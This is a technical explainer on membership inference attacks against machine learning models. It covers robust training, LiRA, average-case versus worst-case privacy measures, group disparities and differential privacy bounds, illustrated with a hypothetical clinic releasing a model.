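Changes too small for a person to notice can often fool an image classifier. Adversarially robust training is meant to prevent this by making the model classify each training image correctly even after the worst alteration within some distance ρ. Yeom and colleagues (2020) analyze how this training affects membership inference.

The robust loss is the highest loss on any input within distance ρ of the record. The proof for the bounded-loss adversary works unchanged with this loss. With the 0–1 loss, an adversary who could always find an alteration that makes the model misclassify the record when one exists, and who said "member" when there was none, would have an advantage equal to the robust generalization gap. This gap is often larger than the ordinary one, because a model can learn to resist alterations of its training images without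 learning to resist alterations of new ones. Real adversaries use a search algorithm that sometimes misses such alterations.

Another attack estimates how far the record is from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Robust training increases this distance for training images, so a large distance suggests membership. The adversary measures the distance in three ways and trains a simple classifier on the same measurements from one shadow model. On a set of face photographs, the attack's advantage was around 0.8 in many settings, which corresponds to about 90% correct guesses. It also beat the robust-loss attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the networks failed to become robust even on their training images, the robust-loss attack was no better than the ordinary bounded-loss attack and sometimes worse.

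The face result needs some caution. The dataset had 1,560 photographs of 12 people, which Yeom and colleagues divided into four equal parts, so each target model trained on only 390 images. For ordinarily trained models, they report results only for the bounded-loss adversary, their weakest attack, so some of the increase may come from using a better attack rather than from robust training. They note, though, that Song and colleagues, who studied the question at the same time with somewhat different attacks, also found that robustness can make a model more vulnerable.

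A later review, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reports that leakage increases with a model's robustness, including for defenses with a mathematical guarantee against small alterations. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found a similar conflict for a different attack, which reconstructs what the faces in the training data look like. Among the defenses they tested that aim to limit the information a model holds about its training data, those that resisted reconstruction better left the model easier to fool with small alterations, in an almost exactly linear relationship.

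But a model can resist reconstruction and still be vulnerable to membership inference. Torp and colleagues also trained a face classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It memorized its training images, reaching 99.6% accuracy on them and 0.1% on new ones, and the reconstruction attack failed completely. If non-members also had random labels, the bounded-loss adversary would have an advantage of about 0.995 against this model.

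### Larger training sets

Each record has less influence on a model trained on more records. Aubinais and colleagues prove this for learning algorithms that compute the model from averages over the training set, such as linear regression with fewer features than records. Under mild conditions on the data, the best advantage is at most a constant divided by √n, plus a term that shrinks faster. The constant depends on the population and on what the algorithm averages.

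The generalization gap can shrink faster than this. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, calculate how much a linear regression model's squared error on one record rises when that record is left out of training. With n records, p features and normally distributed data, the average rise is approximately

2 · h · e² / (n − p),

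where h measures how unusual the record's features are and e is how far its label lies from the true trend. With 10 features and 1,010 patients, a patient with a typical h of 10 and an e of 5 mg has a rise of 0.5 mg². For an unusual patient with an h of 40 and an e of 15 mg, it is 18 mg². With ten times as many patients, both values fall to about a tenth, while a limit proportional to 1/√n falls only to about a third. A clinic whose gap has almost disappeared therefore cannot assume that the best possible advantage has disappeared as quickly.

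In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Jälkö and colleagues (2024) used LiRA to attack image classifiers built from a network already trained on other data, mostly by retraining its last layer. In a simplified mathematical model, at a fixed false positive rate, the difference between the true and false positive rates falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class. The real classifiers came close to this rule, particularly at higher false positive rates. More classes also made the classifiers more vulnerable, but less consistently.

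Additional data protected the most exposed records much less. On a set of medical images, the leak for the most exposed record fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.27, so halving it would take about 13 times as much data instead of four. Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how many examples per class a two-class model would need before LiRA did no better than differential privacy with ε = 1, a fairly strong formal guarantee, would allow. At a false positive rate of 10%, they estimated 160 for the average record and 7 million for the most exposed one, though the second estimate is an extrapolation far beyond their data. Networks trained from scratch on the sensitive data seemed to leak more than their rule predicted, so the clinic could not rely on these numbers if it trained a network that way.

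### Models with the same gap

Holding the data fixed makes it easier to see the effect of the gap. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, trained over 1,000 image classifiers with the same architecture on the same 30,000 pictures and attacked them with LiRA. They varied when training stopped and their use of data augmentation, which shows the model randomly altered copies of its training images. Models with larger gaps generally leaked more, but the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate varied up to tenfold among models with the same accuracy gap. The table shows some of the results.

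| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap, in points | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100% | 76.6% | 23.5 | 19.6% |
| Mirrored images | 98.8% | 72.6% | 26.2 | 4.5% |
| No augmentation, stopped early | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| Cropped images | 95.8% | 84.3% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| All augmentations together | 94.9% | 89.2% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

Mirroring widened the gap slightly but cut the true positive rate by three quarters. The model stopped early has a gap of 17.7 points, so someone who only checks whether each prediction is right has an advantage of about 0.18. Yet at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA finds hardly more members than guessing would. The model leaks a little about many records without giving strong evidence about any of them. Combining all the augmentations protected members about as well as stopping early did at this false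 positive rate, and made the model far more accurate.

Carlini and colleagues reported that models with similar gaps could differ a hundredfold in vulnerability and that more accurate models tended to leak more. Rahmani and colleagues found that the gap predicted vulnerability better than test accuracy did. They suspect that the earlier models trained on different records, some of them harder to protect. Their own design removes that source of variation, but their results therefore apply to one training set, whereas the game of Yeom and colleagues averages over all the sets the challenger might draw.

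The simple loss attack's true negative rate, the share of non-members it correctly rejects, may be a better predictor than the accuracy gap. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) uses this rate to predict how well LiRA will do against a model. The predictions require no shadow models and remained reliable for models with accuracy gaps from almost zero to over 50 points.

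## Average-case resilience and what the average hides

A clinic that wants to publish a model needs an upper limit on how much the model leaks, even to attackers using methods not yet invented. Salem and colleagues express such a limit as p-resilience, the condition that every adversary has an advantage below p. The best adversary against the sum of two coin flips has an advantage of 1/4, so the sum is 0.26-resilient but not 0.25-resilient.

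This resilience is average-case because the game averages over the training set, the challenge record, the trainer's random choices and the coin. If the clinic's pipeline is 0.05-resilient, every adversary guesses correctly less than 52.5% of the time, averaged over all the training sets the clinic might have had and all the records the challenger might show.

Failed attacks cannot prove that claim, however many are tried, though a single attack with an advantage of 0.05 would refute it. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that different attacks identify different members of the same training set. Even three versions of one attack, differing only in whether they used the model's top one, three or ten output values, found partly different members. An auditor who runs one attack and finds little may therefore have missed members that another attack would identify.

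The best advantage is also the average, over all records, of how far each record shifts the distribution of models. We can call this shift the record's individual advantage. A low average limits how many people can have a high individual advantage. If the average is below 0.01, fewer than 2% of the population can have an individual advantage of 0.5 or more, because 2% of people at 0.5 would already bring the average to 0.01. But 2% of a training set of 100,000 records is 2,000 people.

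### Two pipelines with tiny advantages

Suppose that records never repeat and that n is 1,000. In the lottery pipeline, the trainer picks one training record at random and publishes it as the "model". The adversary says "member" if the challenge record is the published one. This happens in 1 of 1,000 member rounds and never in a non-member round, so the advantage is 1/n, or 0.001. No adversary can do better, because when the published record and the challenge record differ, they look like two independent draws from D whether or not the challenge record is a member.

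By this measure the pipeline is excellent, and it gets better as n grows. But every run makes one patient's complete file public, and anyone who has that patient's record can be certain it was in the training set. A larger training set only makes each patient less likely to be the one whose file is published.

In the outlier pipeline, 1% of the population are outliers, such as patients with a very rare combination of laboratory values. The model contains a list of the outliers in its training set and nothing about anyone else. The adversary can be certain about an outlier but has to guess about everyone else, so its average advantage is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. (The adversary can also infer a little about the others from the length of the list, which raises the best average advantage to about 0.011.) For each outlier, the advantage is 1, so the adversary can identify all ten outliers in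 a typical training set.

A third pipeline could give an adversary the same advantage of 0.01 on every patient, so that the adversary would be right about each one 50.5% of the time. No patient would face much risk, yet the pipeline's score would be almost the same as the outlier pipeline's.

Real models can resemble the outlier pipeline. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, looked for exposed records in models that barely overfit. Their attack selects records that look unlike the rest of the data, trains reference models without the chosen record, and tests whether the target model's output on that record would be surprising for a model trained without it. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they found 16 whose membership they could infer with over 90% precision in about 74% of the models they attacked.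 Even an individual advantage of 1 for all 16 would add only 0.0008 to the average advantage.

The attack did less well on other data. For 5 patients in a cancer dataset, its precision was 89%, but it made these inferences in only 3.2% of the models. Long and colleagues attribute the leaks to a record's unique influence on the model. A strong influence does not expose a record if other people's records would have affected the model in the same way. The influence can also appear in the model's output on other records. For one person in a table of census incomes, querying the model on that person's own record never revealed membership, but querying it on related records did so with 100% precision in at least 14% of the models.

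### Changing one draw at a time

To find people whose risk the average hides, we can let the adversary pick the challenge record instead of drawing it at random, as Chang and Shokri (2020) do in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*. When choosing, the adversary knows the training algorithm, D and n, but not the other training records. The score is then the highest individual advantage in the population rather than the mean. Salem and colleagues describe this as worst-case resilience for an average dataset, since the challenger still draws the rest of the data at random.

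An auditor may instead want to know the risk to one particular patient. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines a game for a fixed record. In each round, the challenger draws a new dataset, trains one model with the record and one without it, and gives the adversary one of the two. The game measures the adversary's advantage on that record, averaged over possible draws of the rest of the dataset.

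*Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* analyzes this game for a simple model, the average of the training records. The adversary's best advantage against a record depends on the record's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the center of D in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between features. If the data are normally distributed and n is large, the advantage at distance d is approximately erf(d/√(8n)). With 1,000 patients and one laboratory value, the advantage is about 0.013 against a patient one standard deviation from the average and about 0.05 against a patient four standard deviations away. Evidence adds up across values, as it did across positions in the genome, so if the clinic publishes the averages of 100 independent laboratory values, even a typical patient is at a distance of 10 and the advantage is about 0.13.

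Ye and colleagues also define a game that fixes both the record and the rest of the dataset, so the only randomness left is in the training and the coin flip. If training is deterministic, the advantage is 1 when the record changes the model and 0 when it doesn't.

In another variant, the challenger trains one model, keeps it for every round and draws only the challenge records at random. Many practical tests work this way because it requires only one target model. This variant is useful for comparing particular attacks on a model, but it can't define resilience, because an adversary could have the fixed training set hard-coded.

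The table gives the advantage of an adversary who says "member" exactly when the published output contains the challenge record.

| What the game fixes | What it still averages over | Lottery | Outlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training set, record, trainer, coin | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| The model and its training set | Record, coin | 0.001 | About 0.01 |
| A record of the adversary's choice | Other records, trainer, coin | 0.001 | 1 |
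| A given record | Other records, trainer, coin | 0.001 | 1 for an outlier, 0 for others |
| A given record and dataset | Trainer, coin | 0.001 | 1 for an outlier, 0 for others |

Letting the adversary choose the record exposes the outlier pipeline. None of these variants exposes the lottery, because nobody is at special risk until the trainer makes its random choice. The harm is visible only for a particular published model and a particular person together. A "worst-case" measure can therefore miss a lot, and Ye and colleagues caution that the terms "average case" and "worst case" cause confusion unless an author specifies the whole random experiment.

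### The same patient in a different dataset

A patient who is unusual in one clinic's data may closely resemble several patients in another's. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, measured how much this matters by estimating the risk to each record in two ways. For the average estimate, they trained models on many datasets from a larger pool, half with the record and half without. For the specific estimate, they kept one dataset and started training from different random parameters each time, replacing the record with another in half of the runs. Both estimates are for the same record, so the average is over datasets rather than people.

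They called a record high-risk if an attack on it reached an AUC above 0.8 in the specific setup, and counted how many of these records scored as low-risk in the average setup. Most of their targets were synthetic data generators, which learn from a table of real people's data and produce artificial records with similar statistics.

| Target | Data | Records in the dataset | High-risk records rated low-risk |
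|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop (generator) | US census incomes | 1,000 | 94% |
| Synthpop (generator) | UK census | 1,000 | 94% |
| Baynet (generator) | US census incomes | 1,000 | 73% |
| Baynet (generator) | UK census | 1,000 | 67% |
| Neural network classifier | US census incomes | 2,000 | 100% |
| Image classifier | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 40% |

These percentages make the disagreement look larger than it often is, because a record with a specific AUC of 0.81 and an average AUC of 0.79 counts as a miss. For Synthpop on the US incomes, the root-mean-square difference between the two estimates was 0.07. But the difference was above 0.1 for 15% of the records and reached 0.26, which on a scale from 0.5 to 1 is the difference between a modest risk and a serious one. The percentages also leave out people whom the average rates as high-risk but who are safe in this dataset.

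If the average estimate is the mean of the dataset-specific ones, its correlation with them should equal the ratio of its standard deviation to theirs. Guépin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 and a ratio of 0.63 for Synthpop on the US incomes, and 0.88 and 0.81 for the image classifier. This fits the idea that resampling the data averages away differences that are real for the people in one dataset.

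An attacker who knows the dataset can exploit those differences. When Guépin and colleagues gave the attacker the whole dataset except for the target's membership, its mean AUC against Synthpop rose from 0.60 to 0.79 in the specific setup, while a comparably informed attacker in the average setup gained only 0.04. Few real attackers know this much, though partial knowledge might also help.

All of these datasets are small. Guépin and colleagues suspect that in larger datasets, a record that is an outlier in one sample is more likely to be an outlier in the next, which would explain the lower figure for the image classifier. But when they measured risk by the true positive rate instead of the AUC, the image classifier's figure was 67%, higher than the 58% for the classifier trained on incomes. A clinic with 1,000 patients has good reason to test its actual dataset before releasing anything.

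### Averaging over people and averaging over errors

The rules of the game average over people and datasets. The score also averages over the two kinds of error, because accuracy and advantage count a missed member and a false alarm as equally bad. Authors often criticize both kinds of averaging as "average case", but they are separate problems that need different remedies.

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, so the average over users hides the fact that B is practically useless while A is a severe threat to the users it targets.

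Averaging over errors hides a weakness of the simple loss attack, which, like the bounded-loss adversary, is reliable only about non-members. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was always right that they were non-members. At false positive rates below 20%, it found no more members than guessing would.

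Carlini and colleagues therefore propose reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. This avoids averaging over errors but still averages over people. If outliers made up 0.1% of the population instead of 1%, the outlier list and the lottery would both find 0.1% of members with no false alarms. The outlier list would expose the same people whenever they were in the data, while the lottery would expose different people each time. An auditor can tell the two apart only by following individual records through many training runs.

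Average-case resilience also limits the new measure. The advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a 0.01-resilient pipeline must have a true positive rate below 1.1% when the false positive rate is 0.1%. That still allows an attack whose "member" verdicts are right almost 11 times out of 12 when half the candidates are members. A small p keeps the number of such verdicts low but doesn't prevent them from being reliable.

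### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues built LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to do well at low false positive rates. For a given challenge record, it works as follows.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples from the population, half with the record and half without it.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert this to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted scores roughly follow a normal distribution, which the confidences themselves do not.
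3. Compute the mean and variance of the scores from the models trained with the record, and do the same for the models trained without it.
4. Get the target model's score on the record. Divide its probability density under the first normal distribution by its density under the second, and say "member" if the ratio is above a threshold.

The last step follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which thresholding this kind of ratio gives the highest true positive rate for any chosen false positive rate. LiRA only approximates the ideal test because it uses one score instead of the whole model and assumes normal distributions.

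LiRA improves on a single loss threshold by accounting for how hard each record is. Suppose models trained on an unusual patient's record score 6 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and models trained without it score 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the target model scores 6, a confidence of 99.75%, the likelihood ratio is about 15. For an ordinary patient, the averages might be 7 with the record and 6.5 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A target score of 7, a confidence of 99.9%, gives a ratio of only 1.13. The loss threshold would rank the ordinary patient as the likelier member, although the evidence that the unusual patient is a member is far stronger.

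The table shows results from 2021 for attacks on image classifiers, each trained on 25,000 pictures. LiRA used 256 shadow models.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
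| Outliers only (Long and colleagues) | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| One threshold per record (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The attack of Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy in the table because it makes no confident guesses about ordinary records. Yet at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it finds several times as many members as the shadow-model attack. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still finds 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100. For a training set of 25,000 records, 2.2% is 550 members identified, with one false alarm per 100,000 non-members.

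An attacker can also train all the shadow models before choosing a target, if it uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be among them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this method found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack with the same number of shadow models.

These results changed how researchers report attacks. By 2024, Guépin and colleagues were describing the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as a standard measure.

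### Groups within the population

An average over people can also hide a high advantage against one group. Members and non-members come from the same population, so each group makes up the same share of both, and the overall advantage is the average of the adversary's advantages against each group, weighted by group size. If the adversary has an advantage of 0.5 against a minority that makes up 2% of the clinic's patients and 0 against everyone else, the clinic reports 0.01.

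In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) call this difference in attack success between groups disparate vulnerability. It seems to be common. According to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), minority groups leaked more in every dataset tested. Smaller groups have fewer similar records to hide one person's influence on the model.

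An attack that treats everyone alike can miss the disparity between groups. In slides on the work with Shokri, Chang reports an experiment on synthetic data with four groups. Such an attack correctly classified 52.9% of records in the most exposed group and 51.2% to 51.8% in the others. A separate attack for each group reached 61.8% in the most exposed group and at most 52.8% elsewhere. *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities* (Purkait, 2025) similarly improved a likelihood-ratio attack by comparing each record with non-members from its own group, and the gain held even at extremely low false positive rates.

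Making a model fairer can make this worse. Chang also attacked a model trained to satisfy equalized odds, a rule that requires the same error rates in every group. The separate attack's accuracy in the most exposed group rose from 61.8% to 69.2%, probably because a model can match the error rates of a small group only by fitting its few records more closely. The effect depends on the fairness method. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* found that some methods lowered the risk to particular groups while others shifted it unevenly.

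In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that audits based on the average-case game underestimate these gaps. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with and without differential privacy, which adds noise to limit each record's influence. They treated each digit as a group and measured the gap in membership advantage between the most and least exposed digits.

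| How the attack sets its loss threshold | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, differentially private training |
|---|---|---|
| One for all records | 2.45 points | 2.63 points |
| One per digit | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |
| One per record | 4.92 points | 3.54 points |

Private training appears to widen the gap slightly when the attack uses a single threshold, but to narrow it when the attack uses a separate threshold for each record. An auditor who used the weaker, single-threshold attack would draw the wrong conclusion about the defense.

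Yang and colleagues blame the average-case game, but their evidence points more to the attacks. The adversary in Yeom and colleagues' game sees the challenge record, so it can use a different threshold for each record, and the best adversary would. Yang and colleagues also average the individual advantages within each group. Their method is therefore a stronger attack in much the same game, with results reported by group.

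Choosing a separate threshold for each record can also exaggerate the risk. The audit used 400 training runs, and any given record was in the training set for about half of them. If an auditor picks each record's best threshold after seeing those runs, a record that leaks nothing will still show an advantage of about 0.06 by chance. This should raise the measured advantage by a similar amount for all digits, so it affects the gap between groups less than the level of risk measured in each.

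### The case for the average, and the dispute over harm

The average is sometimes the measure the clinic needs. Suppose it is choosing between two training algorithms and no patient stands out as needing special protection. If each exposure does about the same harm and the harms add up, the algorithm with the lower average risk does less harm in total. A patient who is deciding whether to take part, and has no reason to think their record is unusual, also faces roughly the average risk.

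Average-case resilience also takes less computation to measure, because one trained model provides thousands of members on which to test an attack. Yang and colleagues point out that an auditor who tests records one at a time must train a new set of models for each. At 400 models per record, testing 600 records would take 240,000 models.

If a clinic tells every patient that taking part will not expose them, that promise covers even the patient with the strangest laboratory values, and an average over all patients can't support it. Carlini and colleagues say that privacy is not an average-case metric. Salem and colleagues take a more flexible view. They argue that no single game is best in all circumstances and that users should design one that fits the threat they face.

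A different objection is that neither the average nor the worst case matters much, because membership attacks seldom reveal anything. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* sets five conditions for a real threat. The data must let an attacker learn something sensitive. The model must not be badly overfitted, and it must be accurate enough that someone would use it. The attack must be reliable when members are rare, and it must not require too much computation. Only 37 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset came with enough information to check for overfitting. Ten of those had a gap of 10 points or less between training and test accuracy, and only seven of the ten also came close to the best known accuracy. No attack in the review met all five conditions.

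The review's deeper argument, which it calls the membership paradox, is that the attacker can't learn anything both new and certain. If the training data cover only part of a population, somebody outside the data may share the target's known attributes, so the attacker can't be certain of having found the right person. If the data cover everyone, the target's membership is already known.

This argument is strong for attacks that use membership to infer another attribute. It is much weaker for the clinic, where membership itself reveals the diagnosis, and the review concedes that membership in a sensitive dataset can violate privacy on its own. The adversary in the game also has the complete record, including all its laboratory values, which few people have.

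The review also criticizes these attacks for flagging different people when someone retrains the model. This does weaken an attacker's confidence in any single verdict if the attack makes many mistakes. But inconsistency alone is not reassuring, because the lottery pipeline publishes a different patient's file every time and fully exposes that patient.

Whether an attack is practical depends on the model. According to the review, LiRA takes too much computation for most realistic settings because it needs 32 to 256 shadow models. Carlini and colleagues report that one of their CIFAR models trains in six minutes, so training 256 takes about 26 hours, and the attacker can reuse them against every record. Training that many shadow models is practical for an attack on a small clinical model but not for one on a large language model.

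The choice of measure also affects which defense a clinic adopts. The review warns that noise added to protect everyone can reduce accuracy, and that in medicine even a 1% drop can have serious consequences, particularly for rare diseases. It favors targeted defenses, such as replacing outlying or otherwise vulnerable values before training. To do that, the clinic has to know which records are vulnerable, and the average advantage doesn't identify them.

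## What guarantees resilience, and what resilience guarantees

Failed attacks can't establish resilience, so a clinic has to prove that replacing one record barely changes which model its training algorithm is likely to return. Differential privacy is the usual way to state this condition.

### Differential privacy

Take two training sets, S and S′, that have n records each and differ in only one of them. A training algorithm T is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible models,

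Pr[T(S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) is in R].

With ε = 0.1, replacing one patient multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, or about 1.11. With ε = 1 the maximum factor is about 2.7, and with ε = 4 it is about 55. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. The definition does not refer to the population distribution D and covers every pair of neighboring training sets, including pairs that D would almost never produce.

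A deterministic algorithm can't satisfy the ε version unless it ignores its data. For example, the sum of two coin flips is always 0 for the list 00 and never 0 for the list 01, and multiplying a probability of zero by e^ε still gives zero. The clinic therefore has to add noise. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) describes one standard choice, Laplace noise with a scale equal to the largest change one record can cause, divided by ε. Replacing one flip changes the sum by at most 1, so ε = 0.1 requires a scale of 10. An error of about 10 hardly matters in a sum of a million flips.

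### From ε to the advantage

Yeom and colleagues prove that an ε-differentially private algorithm limits every adversary's advantage to e^ε − 1. Their proof swaps one record. Let S = (z_1, …, z_n) be the training set, let z′ be another record drawn from D, and let S^(i) be S with z_i replaced by z′. The adversary receives z_i as the challenge record, which is a member if the challenger trained on S. If the challenger trained on S^(i) instead, z_i is a draw from D that was not used in training, as when b = 1. The swap therefore turns a member round into a non-member round with the same challenge record.

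Let R be the set of models for which the adversary calls z_i a member. Differential privacy gives

Pr[T(S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S^(i)) is in R].

Averaged over all draws and all positions i, the left side becomes the true positive rate and the probability on the right becomes the false positive rate. Hence

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR ≤ e^ε − 1.

(Yeom and colleagues count "non-member" verdicts instead, but the steps are the same.) The bound reaches 1 when ε is ln 2, or about 0.69. No advantage can exceed 1, so the clinic learns nothing from the bound when ε is larger. Yeom and colleagues add that an ε small enough for the bound to be useful can make a model less accurate.

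The last step of the proof is wasteful. It replaces the false positive rate by 1, but an adversary with a false positive rate of 1 calls everyone a member and has no advantage at all. Humphries and colleagues get a better bound by applying differential privacy to both verdicts. With δ included, this gives two inequalities:

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ), which rearranges to

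advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | no information | 0.46 |
| 2 | no information | 0.76 |
| 4 | no information | 0.96 |

Humphries and colleagues first prove their bound for an adversary who knows the other n − 1 records and both candidates for the last place. The adversary in the basic game sees only one candidate and can't do as well. To see why, fix the other records and a possible model θ, and let p(z) be the probability that training returns θ when z takes the last place. For a member, the probability of θ is p(z), while for a non-member it is the average of p over all of D. The values of p lie within a factor e^ε of each other, so p(z) and the average differ by less than that factor. In the worst case, p takes only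 two values a factor e^ε apart, and a share 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) of records has the higher one. The advantage is then (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is Humphries and colleagues' bound with ε halved. The limit for the basic game is therefore 0.24 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 4.

### What ε covers that the average hides

Differential privacy guarantees the clinic that TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR for each person separately and at every false positive rate, not only on average. At ε = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% finds at most 0.27% of members. If the clinic knew only that the advantage was below 0.46, the same attack might find 46%.

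De Fondeville expresses this as a relative disclosure risk, the largest factor by which a "member" verdict can raise an attacker's belief that someone is in the data. Under ε-differential privacy, this factor is at most e^ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If 1% of candidates are patients of the clinic and ε = 1, a "member" verdict can raise the attacker's belief that a candidate is a patient from 1% to at most about 2.7%. The outlier list and the lottery from the previous section both violate differential privacy, because each can publish something that would be impossible if a particular patient were not in the data.

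Differential privacy with a positive δ can permit the lottery. Replacing one of the n records changes the lottery's output with probability 1/n, so the lottery is (0, 1/n)-differentially private. The bound of Humphries and colleagues then equals δ = 1/n, which is exactly the lottery's advantage. Yet every run still publishes one patient's file, so δ should be well below 1/n.

Even then, the two parameters do not fully describe the risk. De Fondeville calls it a catastrophic failure when an attacker can become certain of someone's membership, as when a mechanism publishes a random record in full. Gaussian noise also needs a positive δ, but it avoids this kind of failure because an attacker's confidence can come close to certainty without reaching it.

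### Turning one attack into another

A clinic might want to protect more than membership. Salem and colleagues compare threats through reductions, which turn an attack on one game into an attack on another. Game G is reducible to game H if there is a constant c > 0 such that, from any adversary against H, we can build an adversary against G with at least c times the advantage. If G is p-resilient, then H is p/c-resilient, because an attack on H with advantage above p/c would give an attack on G with advantage above p. When c is tiny, p/c may be above 1, in which case the reduction still holds but gives no useful bound.

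In attribute inference, the adversary gets the model and an incomplete record and guesses the missing attribute, such as a patient's genetic marker. Yeom and colleagues define the advantage as the success rate on members minus the success rate on fresh draws from D. The subtraction removes what can be inferred from the model about everybody, so the advantage measures the risk a patient takes by joining the study. They also describe an alternative that compares the adversary with the best guess made without the model, which measures the risk a researcher creates by releasing the model.

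Any attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack with the same advantage. The membership adversary has the complete record, so it can hide the attribute, run the attribute adversary on the rest, and output "member" if the guess is right. Its true positive rate is the attribute adversary's success rate on members, and its false positive rate is the success rate on fresh draws. So a pipeline that is 0.05-resilient to membership inference is also 0.05-resilient to inference of any attribute.

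Going the other way costs a factor of m, the number of values the attribute can take. The attribute adversary picks one of the m values at random, fills it in, and asks the membership adversary about the completed record. If the answer is "member", it outputs that value, and otherwise it gives no answer. It can be right only if it happened to pick the true value, so its advantage is 1/m times the membership advantage. With ten possible values, a membership advantage of 0.5 becomes an attribute advantage of 0.05. (The argument assumes that the known part and the attribute together determine the whole record.)

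Much of that loss comes from guessing only once. A perfect membership adversary could test all m values of a patient's marker and would usually accept only the true one. Yeom and colleagues tried such an attack on real data, choosing the most common value among those the membership adversary accepted. The attack could beat an earlier attribute attack by a wide margin when the model overfitted heavily.

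Salem and colleagues also write differential privacy as a game. The adversary chooses n − 1 training records and two candidates, z0 and z1. The challenger flips a coin to pick one candidate, trains on it and the chosen records, and asks the adversary which candidate it used. Any membership adversary can play this game by drawing all the records from D, as the challenger would have done, and then making its usual guess from the model and z0. Only the party drawing the records has changed, so the advantage is the same and c is 1. A clinic that proves resilience in the differential privacy game is therefore also resilient in the basic game and against attribute inference.

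### Why average-case resilience does not carry upward

Resilience in the basic game does not guarantee any resilience in the differential privacy game. Salem and colleagues prove this with the coin-sum pipeline, where the adversary's advantage in the basic game is at most 1/√n for n flips, or 0.001 for a million flips. If someone knows 999,999 of those flips, of which 500,311 are ones, and the clinic publishes a sum of 500,312, they can work out that the last flip is a 1. In the differential privacy game, the adversary can choose the 999,999 flips, name 0 and 1 as the candidates for the last one, and win every round. No positive constant c could link the two games, because 1/√n would have to stay above c for every n, but it approaches 0 as n grows.

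For an ordinary adversary, the other flips act as noise whose sum has a standard deviation of about 500, which hides a change of 1. This protection depends entirely on what the adversary doesn't know, so it weakens as the adversary learns more. Someone who knows all but 10,000 of the flips can subtract the known ones, which leaves a coin-sum pipeline of 10,000 flips, where the best advantage is about 0.004. If all but 100 are known, the best advantage is about 0.04. No adversary can subtract Laplace noise this way, because the clinic never reveals it.

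The example also shows that resilience to membership inference does not imply resilience to reconstruction, in which the adversary has to produce a training record instead of recognizing one. The usual reconstruction game gives the adversary the other n − 1 records, and in the coin-sum pipeline this is enough to recover the last one exactly. This is surprising because reconstruction seems harder than membership inference, and Salem and colleagues attribute it to the difference in what the two adversaries know. When both know the other records, reconstruction is the harder task, as expected. An adversary that can reconstruct the missing record with probability γ, to within less than half the distance between two candidates, can pick the nearer candidate and have a membership advantage of at least 2γ − 1.

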